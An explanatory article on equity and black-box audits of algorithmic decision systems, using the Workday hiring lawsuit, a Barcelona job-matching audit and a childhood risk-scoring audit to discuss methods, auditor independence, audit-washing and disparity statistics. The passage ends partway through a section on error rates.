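# Equity audits and black-box audits of algorithmic systems, and whether they hold anyone to account for biased outcomes

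## What equity audits and black-box audits are, and where they come from

An equity audit is a review of whether a system and the organisation using it give some groups of people worse access, treatment or results than others, and whether the system's goal is fair. A black-box audit tests a system using only its inputs and outputs, without the code, the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). When applied to algorithms, both kinds of audit usually concern software that sorts people, such as applicants for jobs, loans or public services.

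Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, is suing Workday, a company whose software employers use to take in and screen job applications. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them, and that one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), taking them as true only to decide whether the case could go on. Workday disputes them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's November 2026 filings, in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue and says there is no evidence that its AI features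 scored the great majority of the 15,000 or more people who have joined the age claim. A hearing on whether applicants may sue as a group is due on 9 March 2027.

Mobley cannot see how the software treated his applications, and employers may not be able to either. Judge Rita Lin put an extreme hypothetical to Workday's lawyers. In it, a vendor (the firm that builds and sells a system) knowingly supplies a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions about people) does not know. A black-box auditor could detect this without seeing the code, by sending the tool pairs of CVs that match in everything except the college and comparing the recommendations. An equity auditor would also want to know who applies, who drops out at each stage, what the employer wants the tool to look for, whether that is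 fair, and who can overrule the result.

"Equity" describes an audit's purpose and "black-box" describes the auditor's access, so one audit can be both, as the CV test is. An employer that goes through its own hiring files and interviews its recruiters is doing an equity audit, but not a black-box one. Researchers who probe a search engine from outside for political slant are doing a black-box audit that has little to do with equity between groups.

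Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a British guide for policymakers, separates two senses of the word. A "bias audit" tests one hypothesis using a system's inputs and outputs. A "regulatory inspection" checks a whole system against rules or norms, and also examines documents and the behaviour of the people around the system. Because a bias audit is so narrow, a tool found to treat men and women alike may still disadvantage disabled applicants.

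### From civil rights enforcement to the school audit

Equity auditing began well away from software. American school districts historically produced such reviews mainly because state or federal officials were investigating them for discrimination, as Sparks recounted in *How Does an Equity Audit Work?* (2015). Skrla, Scheurich and colleagues (2004), in *Equity Audits*, turned the practice into something school leaders could do for themselves. They credited its history in civil rights, in curriculum auditing and in some states' accountability systems, and they drew on their own research in schools and districts that had narrowed achievement gaps by race and class. Their version has twelve indicators in three areas:

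- **Teacher quality:** years of experience, level of education, the number of teachers working outside their certified subject, and staff turnover.
- **Programmes:** the proportions of students in special education, in gifted classes and in bilingual education, and the proportion whom the school disciplines.
- **Achievement:** state test results, dropout rates, the share of students on college-preparatory tracks, and participation and scores in college entrance exams.

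The simplest comparison for programmes is proportional representation. If a group makes up 30 per cent of a school's students but 10 per cent of its gifted classes, the gap needs explaining, though it does not by itself establish what went wrong. Auditors compare other indicators with the district average, and Sparks gives a departure of 10 to 20 per cent as a possible sign of inequity. In her example, a district's middle schools have teachers with similar experience and education, but an audit finds annual staff turnover of 60 per cent in the mostly Black and Hispanic schools and 10 per cent in the mostly white ones. Averages can hide the same disparity within a single school, where white students fill an honours track with stable staff and other students are in classes with high teacher turnover.

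School auditors also read documents and interview people. Johnson (2020) lists discipline policies, codes of conduct, school websites and climate surveys among the materials, alongside graduation and attrition reports. Interviews can reveal problems that don't show up in the figures. Sparks cites a five-year study of one high school by Amanda Lewis and John Diamond, who found that staff reprimanded Black students more often than white students for minor breaches such as dress-code violations, even though the written rule was neutral. This was partly because staff expected white parents to complain. An equity audit of an algorithm also needs to examine staff practice, because a tool's effect on people depends on how staff choose it, configure it and act on its output.

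### From housing testers to online platforms

Black-box auditing has different origins, in the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. Civil rights laws did not yet protect the people concerned, so the groups had to rely on persuading people with information, as Vecchione and colleagues explain. Some of them met with the businesses they had audited to discuss the findings.

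This work led to the matched-pair test, which submits cases that differ only in a signal of group membership and compares the results. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, describe the early housing version. Two testers, one white and one Black, presented similar incomes and housing needs to the same landlord or agent and asked about the same type of home. Immediately afterwards, each tester separately recorded how the landlord or agent had treated them.

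After the Fair Housing Act of 1968, testing became a tool of law enforcement. It suited trial courts, which prefer facts about a specific encounter to general patterns. Housing providers complained that testing was entrapment and burdened their business, but the Supreme Court's 1982 ruling in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* helped settle the testers' legal position. By then, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had used the method nationally, running 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas for its 1977 Housing Market Practices Survey.

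Research testing and enforcement testing then became separate practices. A research test needs a representative sample and a fixed procedure, while an enforcement test needs only one encounter, documented well enough to win in court, and its organisers can adapt it as they go. To protect the objectivity of the research, the contracts for HUD's later national studies allowed information about a particular housing provider to guide further enforcement testing, but not to be used as evidence against that provider. By design, a large and careful study could therefore measure discrimination without any individual discriminator facing consequences.

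Researchers also had to account for chance. An agent may show the afternoon visitor fewer flats because she wants to go home, or another customer may take a flat between the two visits. A "gross" measure counts the share of tests in which the white tester did better, including those where the difference was due to chance. A "net" measure subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. HUD's 2000 study estimated the effect of chance directly with a small number of three-person tests, in which two testers of the same race visited after a tester of another race. Any difference in treatment between the two same-race testers could not be due to race.

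Human testers are never quite identical, and by the 2000s many applications had moved online. Both facts favoured the correspondence audit, as *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018) calls it, which replaces live testers with invented applicants presented on paper, by email or in a recording. In a well-known example, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four CVs each, varying the applicants' apparent race. This method gives researchers more control and lets them work at a larger scale, but they can't observe most of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest typically stopped at the invitation to interview.

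In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the audit study to internet platforms. They trace the method to HUD's economists in the 1970s, which leaves out the community groups of twenty years earlier. They sketched five designs, from reading disclosed code to recruiting people to run searches, and noted that the purpose of an audit would change. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much alone. When one company handles nearly all of a country's searches, an audit of search engines is in effect an audit of that company. Sandvig and colleagues expected these audits to resemble investigative reporting and to meet organised corporate opposition.

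Audit studies also raise an ethical problem, because they deceive the people they test and take up their time without consent. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) notes that even telling them afterwards can do harm. Social scientists have generally accepted such studies when the discrimination at stake is serious enough.

### What the auditor can see, and who the auditor is

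Access comes in several forms. The hiring case shows what each would allow.

| Access | What the auditor has | Use in a hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Counts or rates by group | Compare the shares of Black and white applicants who reach an interview |
| Individual records | One entry per person, with the inputs and the decision | Compare applicants with similar qualifications |
| Queries | The ability to submit inputs and observe outputs | Send in matched CVs |
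| White-box access | Permission to inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and activations (the values it computes on the way to an output) | Trace what in a CV moves the score |
| Outside-the-box access | Documents, data and staff that show how people built the system and use it | Read the employer's settings and interview recruiters |

An audit that relies only on totals, records or queries is a black-box audit. One form of access does not necessarily include another, since an auditor may interview every recruiter and never see a model's weights. Records may also lack what the auditor needs. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in the lawsuit contain no ages. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from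 nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, the applicants' experiences cannot by themselves identify the software as the cause, and the auditor needs to know which employers had switched on the feature. This is outside-the-box information. Researchers disagree about how far black-box access can suffice.

An auditor's access depends heavily on who the auditor is. Internal auditors work for the system's vendor or deployer, contracted auditors are outsiders paid by one of them, and independent auditors have no such tie. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that internal and contracted audits usually get more access but may bring less challenge and accountability. Most published bias audits come from independent researchers and investigative journalists, who work without the company's help and rely on outside funding that can influence what they study. A regulator with statutory powers is in a stronger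 position because it can be independent and still compel a company to open its files.

### Discrimination, and who must answer for it

Auditors and courts use some of the same terms. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The demographic parity gap, the difference between the two selection rates, is 20 percentage points. The impact ratio, one group's rate divided by that of the most-selected group, is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 deserves scrutiny. In employment, adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a group, whether or not anyone intended it.

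US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that burdens a group without sufficient justification. Under the 2024 order, Mobley had to point to a significant disparity, a specific employment practice and a causal link between them to plead disparate impact. Judge Lin found that he had done so and let those claims proceed. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has uneven effects is not the same as intending them.

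The tool can produce either kind of discrimination without having a field for race or age. Mobley's CV listed his college and his graduation year, 1995, and he argues that software can infer race and age from such details. A variable that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy.

If an audit finds a difference in outcomes, that can support a claim of disparate impact, but it doesn't establish whether the difference was intended or who should answer for it. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Transparency is only the disclosure of information, and interpretability is people's ability to understand why a system produces a given output.

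Two examples from Sandvig and colleagues show how these differ. American Airlines once ran a booking system, SABRE, that ranked its own flights above better ones, and the airline's president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. That admission changed nothing by itself. In 1984 a federal regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ordered booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The discussion site Reddit has published most of its ranking code, but the code is still hard to interpret, and expert programmers have disagreed in public about what part of it does. A court may be able to hold a company liable without anyone understanding the model's inner workings. Judge Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as the "specific practice" that Mobley had to name, without asking him to explain their calculations.

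In her hypothetical, the employers do not intend to discriminate because they do not know what the tool does, so nobody is liable for intentional discrimination if the law does not reach the vendor. She closed that gap by holding that a vendor can count as an employer's agent when the employer delegates a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet company would not qualify, even if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the program is not involved in deciding who is rejected. Workday maintains that its software is like the spreadsheet. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could settle the question of agency only job by job.

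## How an equity audit is carried out, step by step

Mobley and Workday disagree about which rejections come from the software and which from the recruiters who use it. Equity auditors meet the same difficulty wherever software and staff share a decision, and they deal with it by following people through the whole process. As Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues observed in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the field has few widely adopted standards, but a thorough audit would include these steps:

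1. Fix the purpose of the audit and the terms on which the auditor works.
2. Ask whether the system's target matches its stated goal.
3. Map every stage from entry to final decision.
4. Choose the groups, and combinations of groups, to compare.
5. Compare the people who get through each stage with those who were eligible for it.
6. Hear from the people whom the system affects.
7. Publish the findings, correct the faults and audit again.

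Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, took most of these steps at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The agency finds candidates for employers among its registered jobseekers, and its analysts search for them on TalentClue, an outside vendor's recruitment platform. The audit, published in August 2026, covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

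### Purpose, terms and target

The terms of an audit set what the auditor may examine, by what standard, and who may read the result. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reduces these terms to four questions: who conducts the audit, what it covers, why, and how. It is best for the auditor and client to agree on the answers in writing before they exchange any data, since a client who dislikes the findings may later want a narrower scope or a confidential report.

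FINDHR, a European Union research project on fairness in software that recommends people, funded the Barcelona audit. The funding conditions limited the audit to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell flagged privacy and governance as possible risks but did not assess them. She works for Eticas.ai, a firm that sells audits, and she recommends that organisations monitor fairness continuously with support from independent evaluation providers. Eticas could sell that service, which is a reason for caution about the recommendation more than about the figures.

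The auditor then compares what the system predicts or ranks by (its target) with its owners' stated purpose. The auditor needs an exact definition of the target and some record of the alternatives the designers rejected. An auditor who skips this step can certify that a system treats groups equally even though it pursues the wrong aim. One US health algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs when the aim was to find those most in need of care. In Barcelona the comparison was largely impossible because analysts turn an employer's request for a "suitable" candidate into filters and search words that nobody records, and the vendor has told neither the agency nor the auditor how TalentClue matches and ranks profiles.

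### Mapping the stages

Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and noted what the agency had no means of checking at each.

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any set procedure for spotting discriminatory requirements |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to one analyst | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3 | The analyst chooses filters and keywords | A record of the keywords |
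| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | The matching logic, and a record of the filters used |
| 5 | TalentClue returns a set of profiles | A record of the people left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency keeps no record of when they do. An analyst could leave out every woman, or everyone over fifty, and a later auditor could not tell. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but a black-box test of the platform could not rule it out either, because the platform would be working as designed.

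The records limit what a map like this can show. Galdón-Clavell says that a disparity in the shortlists could come from who registers, from TalentClue's filtering or from the analysts' choices, and that her data can't separate these causes. She can therefore show where women do worse, but not whether the vendor or the deployer is responsible.

### Choosing groups and making the comparisons

Discrimination law sets the minimum list of groups to test. Auditors add intersections, such as older women, because older women can do badly even when women as a whole and older people as a whole do well. In Barcelona, candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group, but women in that group were also the furthest behind men. The choice of groups depends on what data the organisation has recorded. Galdón-Clavell lists sex, age and country of origin among the available data but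 nothing on ethnicity or disability, so she could not test for either.

Each comparison also needs a benchmark, the set of people who could have got through that stage. For registration this is roughly the local labour force, and for a shortlist it is the candidates the search matched to the vacancy. Women were 47.6 per cent of Barcelona's labour force, 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only registration and hiring would report parity. That finding would itself be uncertain, because the agency does not systematically find out whom employers hire.

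The shortlists show larger differences. The ratios below divide women's rate by men's.

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
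| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Three of the ratios are below 0.8. Galdón-Clavell uses the American four-fifths rule only as a benchmark, since neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold. Her statistical tests indicate that chance is unlikely to explain the 0.786 ratio in mid-salary jobs, but they treat every entry as independent, when one person may account for many. The ratio also pools five years of data, so it may not describe any single year well. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3, while the overall rate halved from about 18 to 9 per cent.

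The lack of data on qualifications, skills and experience is more serious, because it made it impossible to compare men and women who could do the job equally well, as an auditor ideally would. Galdón-Clavell instead made comparisons within sectors and pay bands, which rules out some explanations other than bias. The analysts' searches matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary averaged €1,147 less than men's. The women's figure was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, significantly so in 12. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 per cent of the matched candidates but 14.6 per cent of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

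Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that 24 per cent of records lack gender information, but it also gives totals of more than 240,000 each for men and women, which would be nearly all of the 497,000 entries. The 24 per cent must be a share of some other count, perhaps of people. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89 per cent, but their rate in every pay band was below 9.5 per cent, so the bands must leave out many entries.

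Results for the small groups need particular care. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51 per cent, or 0.295 of men's, but with only 285 entries, that is about ten shortlistings. The agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but even at the Spanish candidates' rate of about 0.5 per cent, it would have forwarded only one or two out of 285. For candidates from outside the EU, the paper gives a group size of 242 and a forwarding rate of 0.077 per cent, which would be less than one person. Galdón-Clavell labels both sets of results as indicative, and the second is probably best ignored until someone corrects the figures.

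The dataset contains no candidates aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell heads this result "structural exclusion", but her text allows for three explanations. The service may fail to reach older people, searches or employers' requirements may exclude them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. An exact zero over five years makes the third explanation quite plausible. Counting the older people in the agency's own registration files would help to show which explanation is right.

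### Affected people, publication and correction

People who have been through a system may know, for example, that an office turned them away before they could register. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. This takes time and money, and it can fail if the auditor consults people only after choosing the questions, or reaches only those who stayed in the process. Galdón-Clavell describes no interviews with jobseekers, though talking to a few unemployed people in their late fifties might have explained why their age group was missing.

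Her published paper names the agency and the vendor and gives the ratios. She recommends that organisations in this position log their search terms, standardise how analysts work, let analysts challenge a vacancy's requirements before searching, and make access to documentation and test results a condition of buying software. The paper does not say whether Barcelona Activa has agreed to any of this. The data were almost four years old when the paper was published, so a new audit would be needed to establish whether the disparities persist.

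### The childhood alert system

An earlier Eticas audit examined the target in much more depth. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this work, from 2019 and 2020, on a national childhood alert system in Latin America. (Galdon Clavell also wrote the Barcelona audit, where the name is spelled differently.) Every month the system scores children's risk and gives local offices in pilot areas a priority list, with alerts for the top 5 per cent, so that staff can offer support. The model uses 280 variables from seven administrative sources, in a dataset of 3.9 million children.

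The system's stated purpose is to find children whose rights are at risk, but the model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. According to the auditors, the developers considered five targets and chose this one because the model could predict it best. Many children whose rights are severely violated never enter such a programme, because places are limited, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The list therefore favours children who resemble the agency's past cases.

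The developers' headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. It is easy to mistake for 94 per cent accuracy. Only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated, so most of the ranking involves children who were never close to separation. At the threshold that triggers an alert, the model detected 73 per cent of separations.

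At these rates, out of 100,000 children, about 300 will be separated and the system will flag 5,000. It will flag about 219 of the 300 and miss the other 81. Nearly 4,800 of the flagged children will not be separated, though some may well need help. The auditors recommended showing caseworkers the detection rate instead of the headline figure, so that nobody treats an unflagged child as safe.

Eticas then compared groups and found that the model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. An alert brings an offer of support, so foreign children may miss out on that support. The auditors suspect that migrant children are underrepresented in the data because many lack a national identity number. The ratio alone can't prove this, because it would also arise if foreign children were separated less often.

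The model predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others, even though its developers had deliberately left Indigenous status out. Leaving it out also made the disparity harder to monitor. The model used 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers, and a child was roughly twice as likely to be rated high-risk when it had information about the mother.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not name the country or the client. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, describes a Chilean system with the same target, number of variables and dataset size. Officials told its researchers that the Inter-American Development Bank had paid Eticas to audit the system. This is very probably the system that Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe, although neither source confirms it.

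The developers may have had reasons for some of the choices that Eticas criticised. Eticas objected that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds although its training data included nobody of that age. The Chilean developers explained that the agency's records end at 18, too soon to follow these teenagers for two years, and that they assumed the risks were similar to those at 14 and 15. They also considered uneven scores for poorer families less worrying than they would be in criminal justice, because a high score leads only to an offer of voluntary help. This doesn't address the children whom the model overlooks. It is a fair point about children flagged unnecessarily, though Derechos Digitales notes that an unrequested visit can itself cause conflict in a family.

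The Chilean developers' consultation was thin. They interviewed five national experts, and the consent form that families sign does not mention risk scores.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors do not know whether anyone adopted their recommendations. When Derechos Digitales looked into the Chilean audit from outside, it could find neither the criteria nor the results. The public now has only a summary that the auditors released six years later, which outsiders cannot check against the original.

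### Who pays for an audit, and who can suppress it

Eticas has completed three full audits of systems in the Global South. Clients kept two of them private, one concerning childhood and the other a national job-matching algorithm. The Inter-American Development Bank published the third, which found that Robot Laura, a Brazilian tool that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, underestimated risk most often for younger women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard stress that all three audits took place only because a funder chose to pay, and they consider the unpublished childhood audit more alarming than the published one.

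Working for a funder helped in the childhood case, where it brought broad access to the data. Amnesty International had no such funder when it tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana. It was refused access and published its methods and human rights findings instead of a completed audit.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence? (2026)* grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a separate team that reports to the same managers, and then an outside firm paid by the audited organisation, which is the usual arrangement in "third-party" algorithmic audits. For the top grade, someone other than the audited organisation must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access. By this measure the Barcelona audit does well on payment, because neither the agency nor the vendor funded it,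 but poorly on access, because the vendor could keep its matching logic secret.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues call contracted auditors second parties and reserve "third party" for independent ones. Researchers objected when pymetrics, a hiring-software company, funded a study and marketed it as a third-party audit. HireVue, another hiring-software company, put its audit report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting the results. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that companies in other industries have long compromised auditors by selecting and paying them, and have used confidentiality agreements to hide findings.

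Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress. This seems a sensible and easy precaution, and it would have prevented the outcome in the childhood case. It may also deter some clients from commissioning an audit, which is why Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of their money. They too have an interest, since the Eticas Foundation, which published their paper, is the nonprofit arm of a firm that would gain work from such a rule.

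### Audit-washing and the proposed standards

The German Marshall Fund uses the term "audit-washing" for audits that are inadequate or lack clear standards, and that give false assurance that a company complies with laws and norms. An honest auditor can contribute to audit-washing by answering a narrow question well and then leaving the client to advertise the result as if it answered a broader one.

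The Fund's main case is less clear-cut. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' final report, made public in 2020, was 89 pages long and severe, so it hardly gave false assurance. The Fund objects that no agreed standard defined failure and nothing obliged the company to change. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would not make every change the auditors had called for.

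*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving algorithmic audits rules like those for financial audits. In its "criterion audit", the auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions taken from a law or standard. The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the company's documents and verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report must state whether the system met each condition and give an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditor must either have no contract with the company or, if the company pays, follow strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

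Lam and colleagues, who all work for the auditing firm BABL AI, acknowledge that little stops a company from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. A firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may therefore lose business. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, which concerns the companies building the most advanced models, proposes that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved disclose theirs.

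An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), now also sets requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, says that AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in the UK, which raises concerns about independence. The new standard may make certifiers more competent and consistent, but the certificate covers a company's management processes, so a company could hold one even if its hiring tool shortlists too few women.

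A poor standard can also make matters worse. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied five audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five could count as compliant with the relevant standard, ASB 018. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to test where the software fails and restrict its use to match, but none of the five audits set such limits. Vague instructions to "address" or "consider" a matter let laboratories comply with little or no testing. At least one judge has counted compliance in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards spell out who must do what, and that people other than the intended users help to write them.

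Even an audit with a precise standard usually does not examine the system's goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance check and reaches the public with an audit's authority, even if no one intends to conceal discrimination.

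Ragnedda and Ruiu's "power test" would require every important audit to establish who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, including not automating at all. The audit would also have to establish who controls the data, the model and the contracts, who benefits, who bears the errors, and whether people can contest a decision and obtain a remedy. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, without creating a new regulator.

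Auditors can answer much of this from documents and interviews, as Eticas did when it established why the childhood system's developers had chosen family separation as their target. Lam and colleagues want conditions on which an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion, but whether a goal is fair is harder to put in that form. It is a political judgement, and auditors have no special authority to make it. Ragnedda and Ruiu would give affected communities standing to influence a system's objectives before anyone deploys it.

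## How a disparity is calculated

After settling which groups to compare and who was eligible at each stage, an auditor starts with the size of two groups and the number of people in each who received the favourable result. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 240 of the 400 applicants in group A and 45 of the 100 in group B. The selection rates are 240 ÷ 400, or 60 per cent, for group A and 45 ÷ 100, or 45 per cent, for group B. Group B's impact ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75, and the demographic parity gap is 60 − 45, or 15 percentage points.

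The ratio and the gap can give very different impressions. If a tool recommends 5 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B, the gap is only 3 percentage points but the ratio is 0.4. If it recommends 96 and 88 per cent, the ratio is a high 0.92, but the tool rejects group B at three times the rate of group A. An auditor should therefore publish the selection rates so that readers can work out either measure.

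### Size and chance

An impact ratio takes no account of how many people it covers. The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce if group membership made no difference. Write *a* and *b* for the two selection rates, *m* and *n* for the sizes of the groups, and *q* for the selection rate of everyone together:

z = (a − b) ÷ √[q(1 − q)(1/m + 1/n)]

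In the example, *q* is 285 ÷ 500, or 0.57. The square root is about 0.055, and z is 0.15 ÷ 0.055, or about 2.7. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 0.7 per cent of the time. By convention, statisticians call a result significant when that figure is below 5 per cent, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. Most screening software gives the same answer to the same application every time, so "chance" here mainly means who happened to apply.

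If the tool instead recommends 48 of 80 people in group A and 9 of 20 in group B, the rates, ratio and gap are unchanged, but z falls to about 1.2, and chance would produce a gap this large about 23 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 9 points in group B's favour to 39 points in group A's. For the larger sample, it runs from 4 to 26 points, all in group A's favour. With the smaller sample and group A's rate still at 60 per cent, the gap would be statistically significant only if the tool recommended seven or fewer people from group B, an impact ratio of 0.58 or lower.

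Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten, that each hire 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men instead. For numbers this small, courts have accepted Fisher's exact test, which compares the actual result with every other way the same number of hires could have been split between the groups. Five hires from ten men and ten women cannot split more evenly than three and two, so the test finds no evidence of a disparity. Even at the larger firm, z is only about 1.6.

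Very large samples create the reverse problem. If a tool recommends 60 per cent of 40,000 people in one group and 58 per cent of 10,000 in another, z is about 3.6 but the impact ratio is 0.97. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but few people would call it substantial. Many auditors therefore require a difference to be large enough to matter as well as statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which analyses 4.2 million applications scored by the vendor pymetrics, counts adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

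The four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) already allows for these problems. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of applicants unusual. Software developers often use 0.8 as a test of legality, though it has never been one. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

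They also warn that such tests are easier to game when developers build a model to pass them. In the opening example, a developer could raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 by picking three more people from group B at random. The tool would be no better at judging group B's applicants, and the remaining gap would still be statistically significant, with a z of about 2.2.

The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing it reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office (OPM) has since removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised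 To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission planned to act in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would not by itself remove disparate impact from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute. Auditors could also keep calculating the ratio without the guidelines.

### How pooling hides a disparity

The choice of records to combine can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose one vendor's tool screens applicants for warehouse jobs and finance jobs, and each group sends 400 applications.

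| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.71 for A |
| Finance jobs | 180 of 300 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.50 for B |
| All jobs | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.96 for A |

Each job has a large and highly significant disparity, with a z of about 3.6 in the warehouse and 5.2 in finance. The two disparities favour different groups, so they almost cancel out in the total, where z is about 0.7. A vendor could publish the bottom row in good faith, but it would not show the disparity that group B applicants face in finance.

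Pooling can also create a disparity. If the tool recommended 70 per cent of warehouse applicants and 30 per cent of finance applicants in each group, neither job would show a gap. But with the applicant numbers in the table, the pooled rates would be 40 per cent for group A and 60 per cent for group B, because more of group A applied for the finance job, which is harder to get.

US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so auditors have good reason to do the same. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities at pymetrics that did not show in the vendor's pooled figures.

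### Errors, calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates take no account of whether the tool was right about anyone. Where the true outcome later becomes known, an auditor can compare mistakes as well. For a tool that flags people as likely to commit another crime, the main measures are:

- **False positive rate (FPR):** the people flagged who did not reoffend, divided by everyone who did not reoffend.
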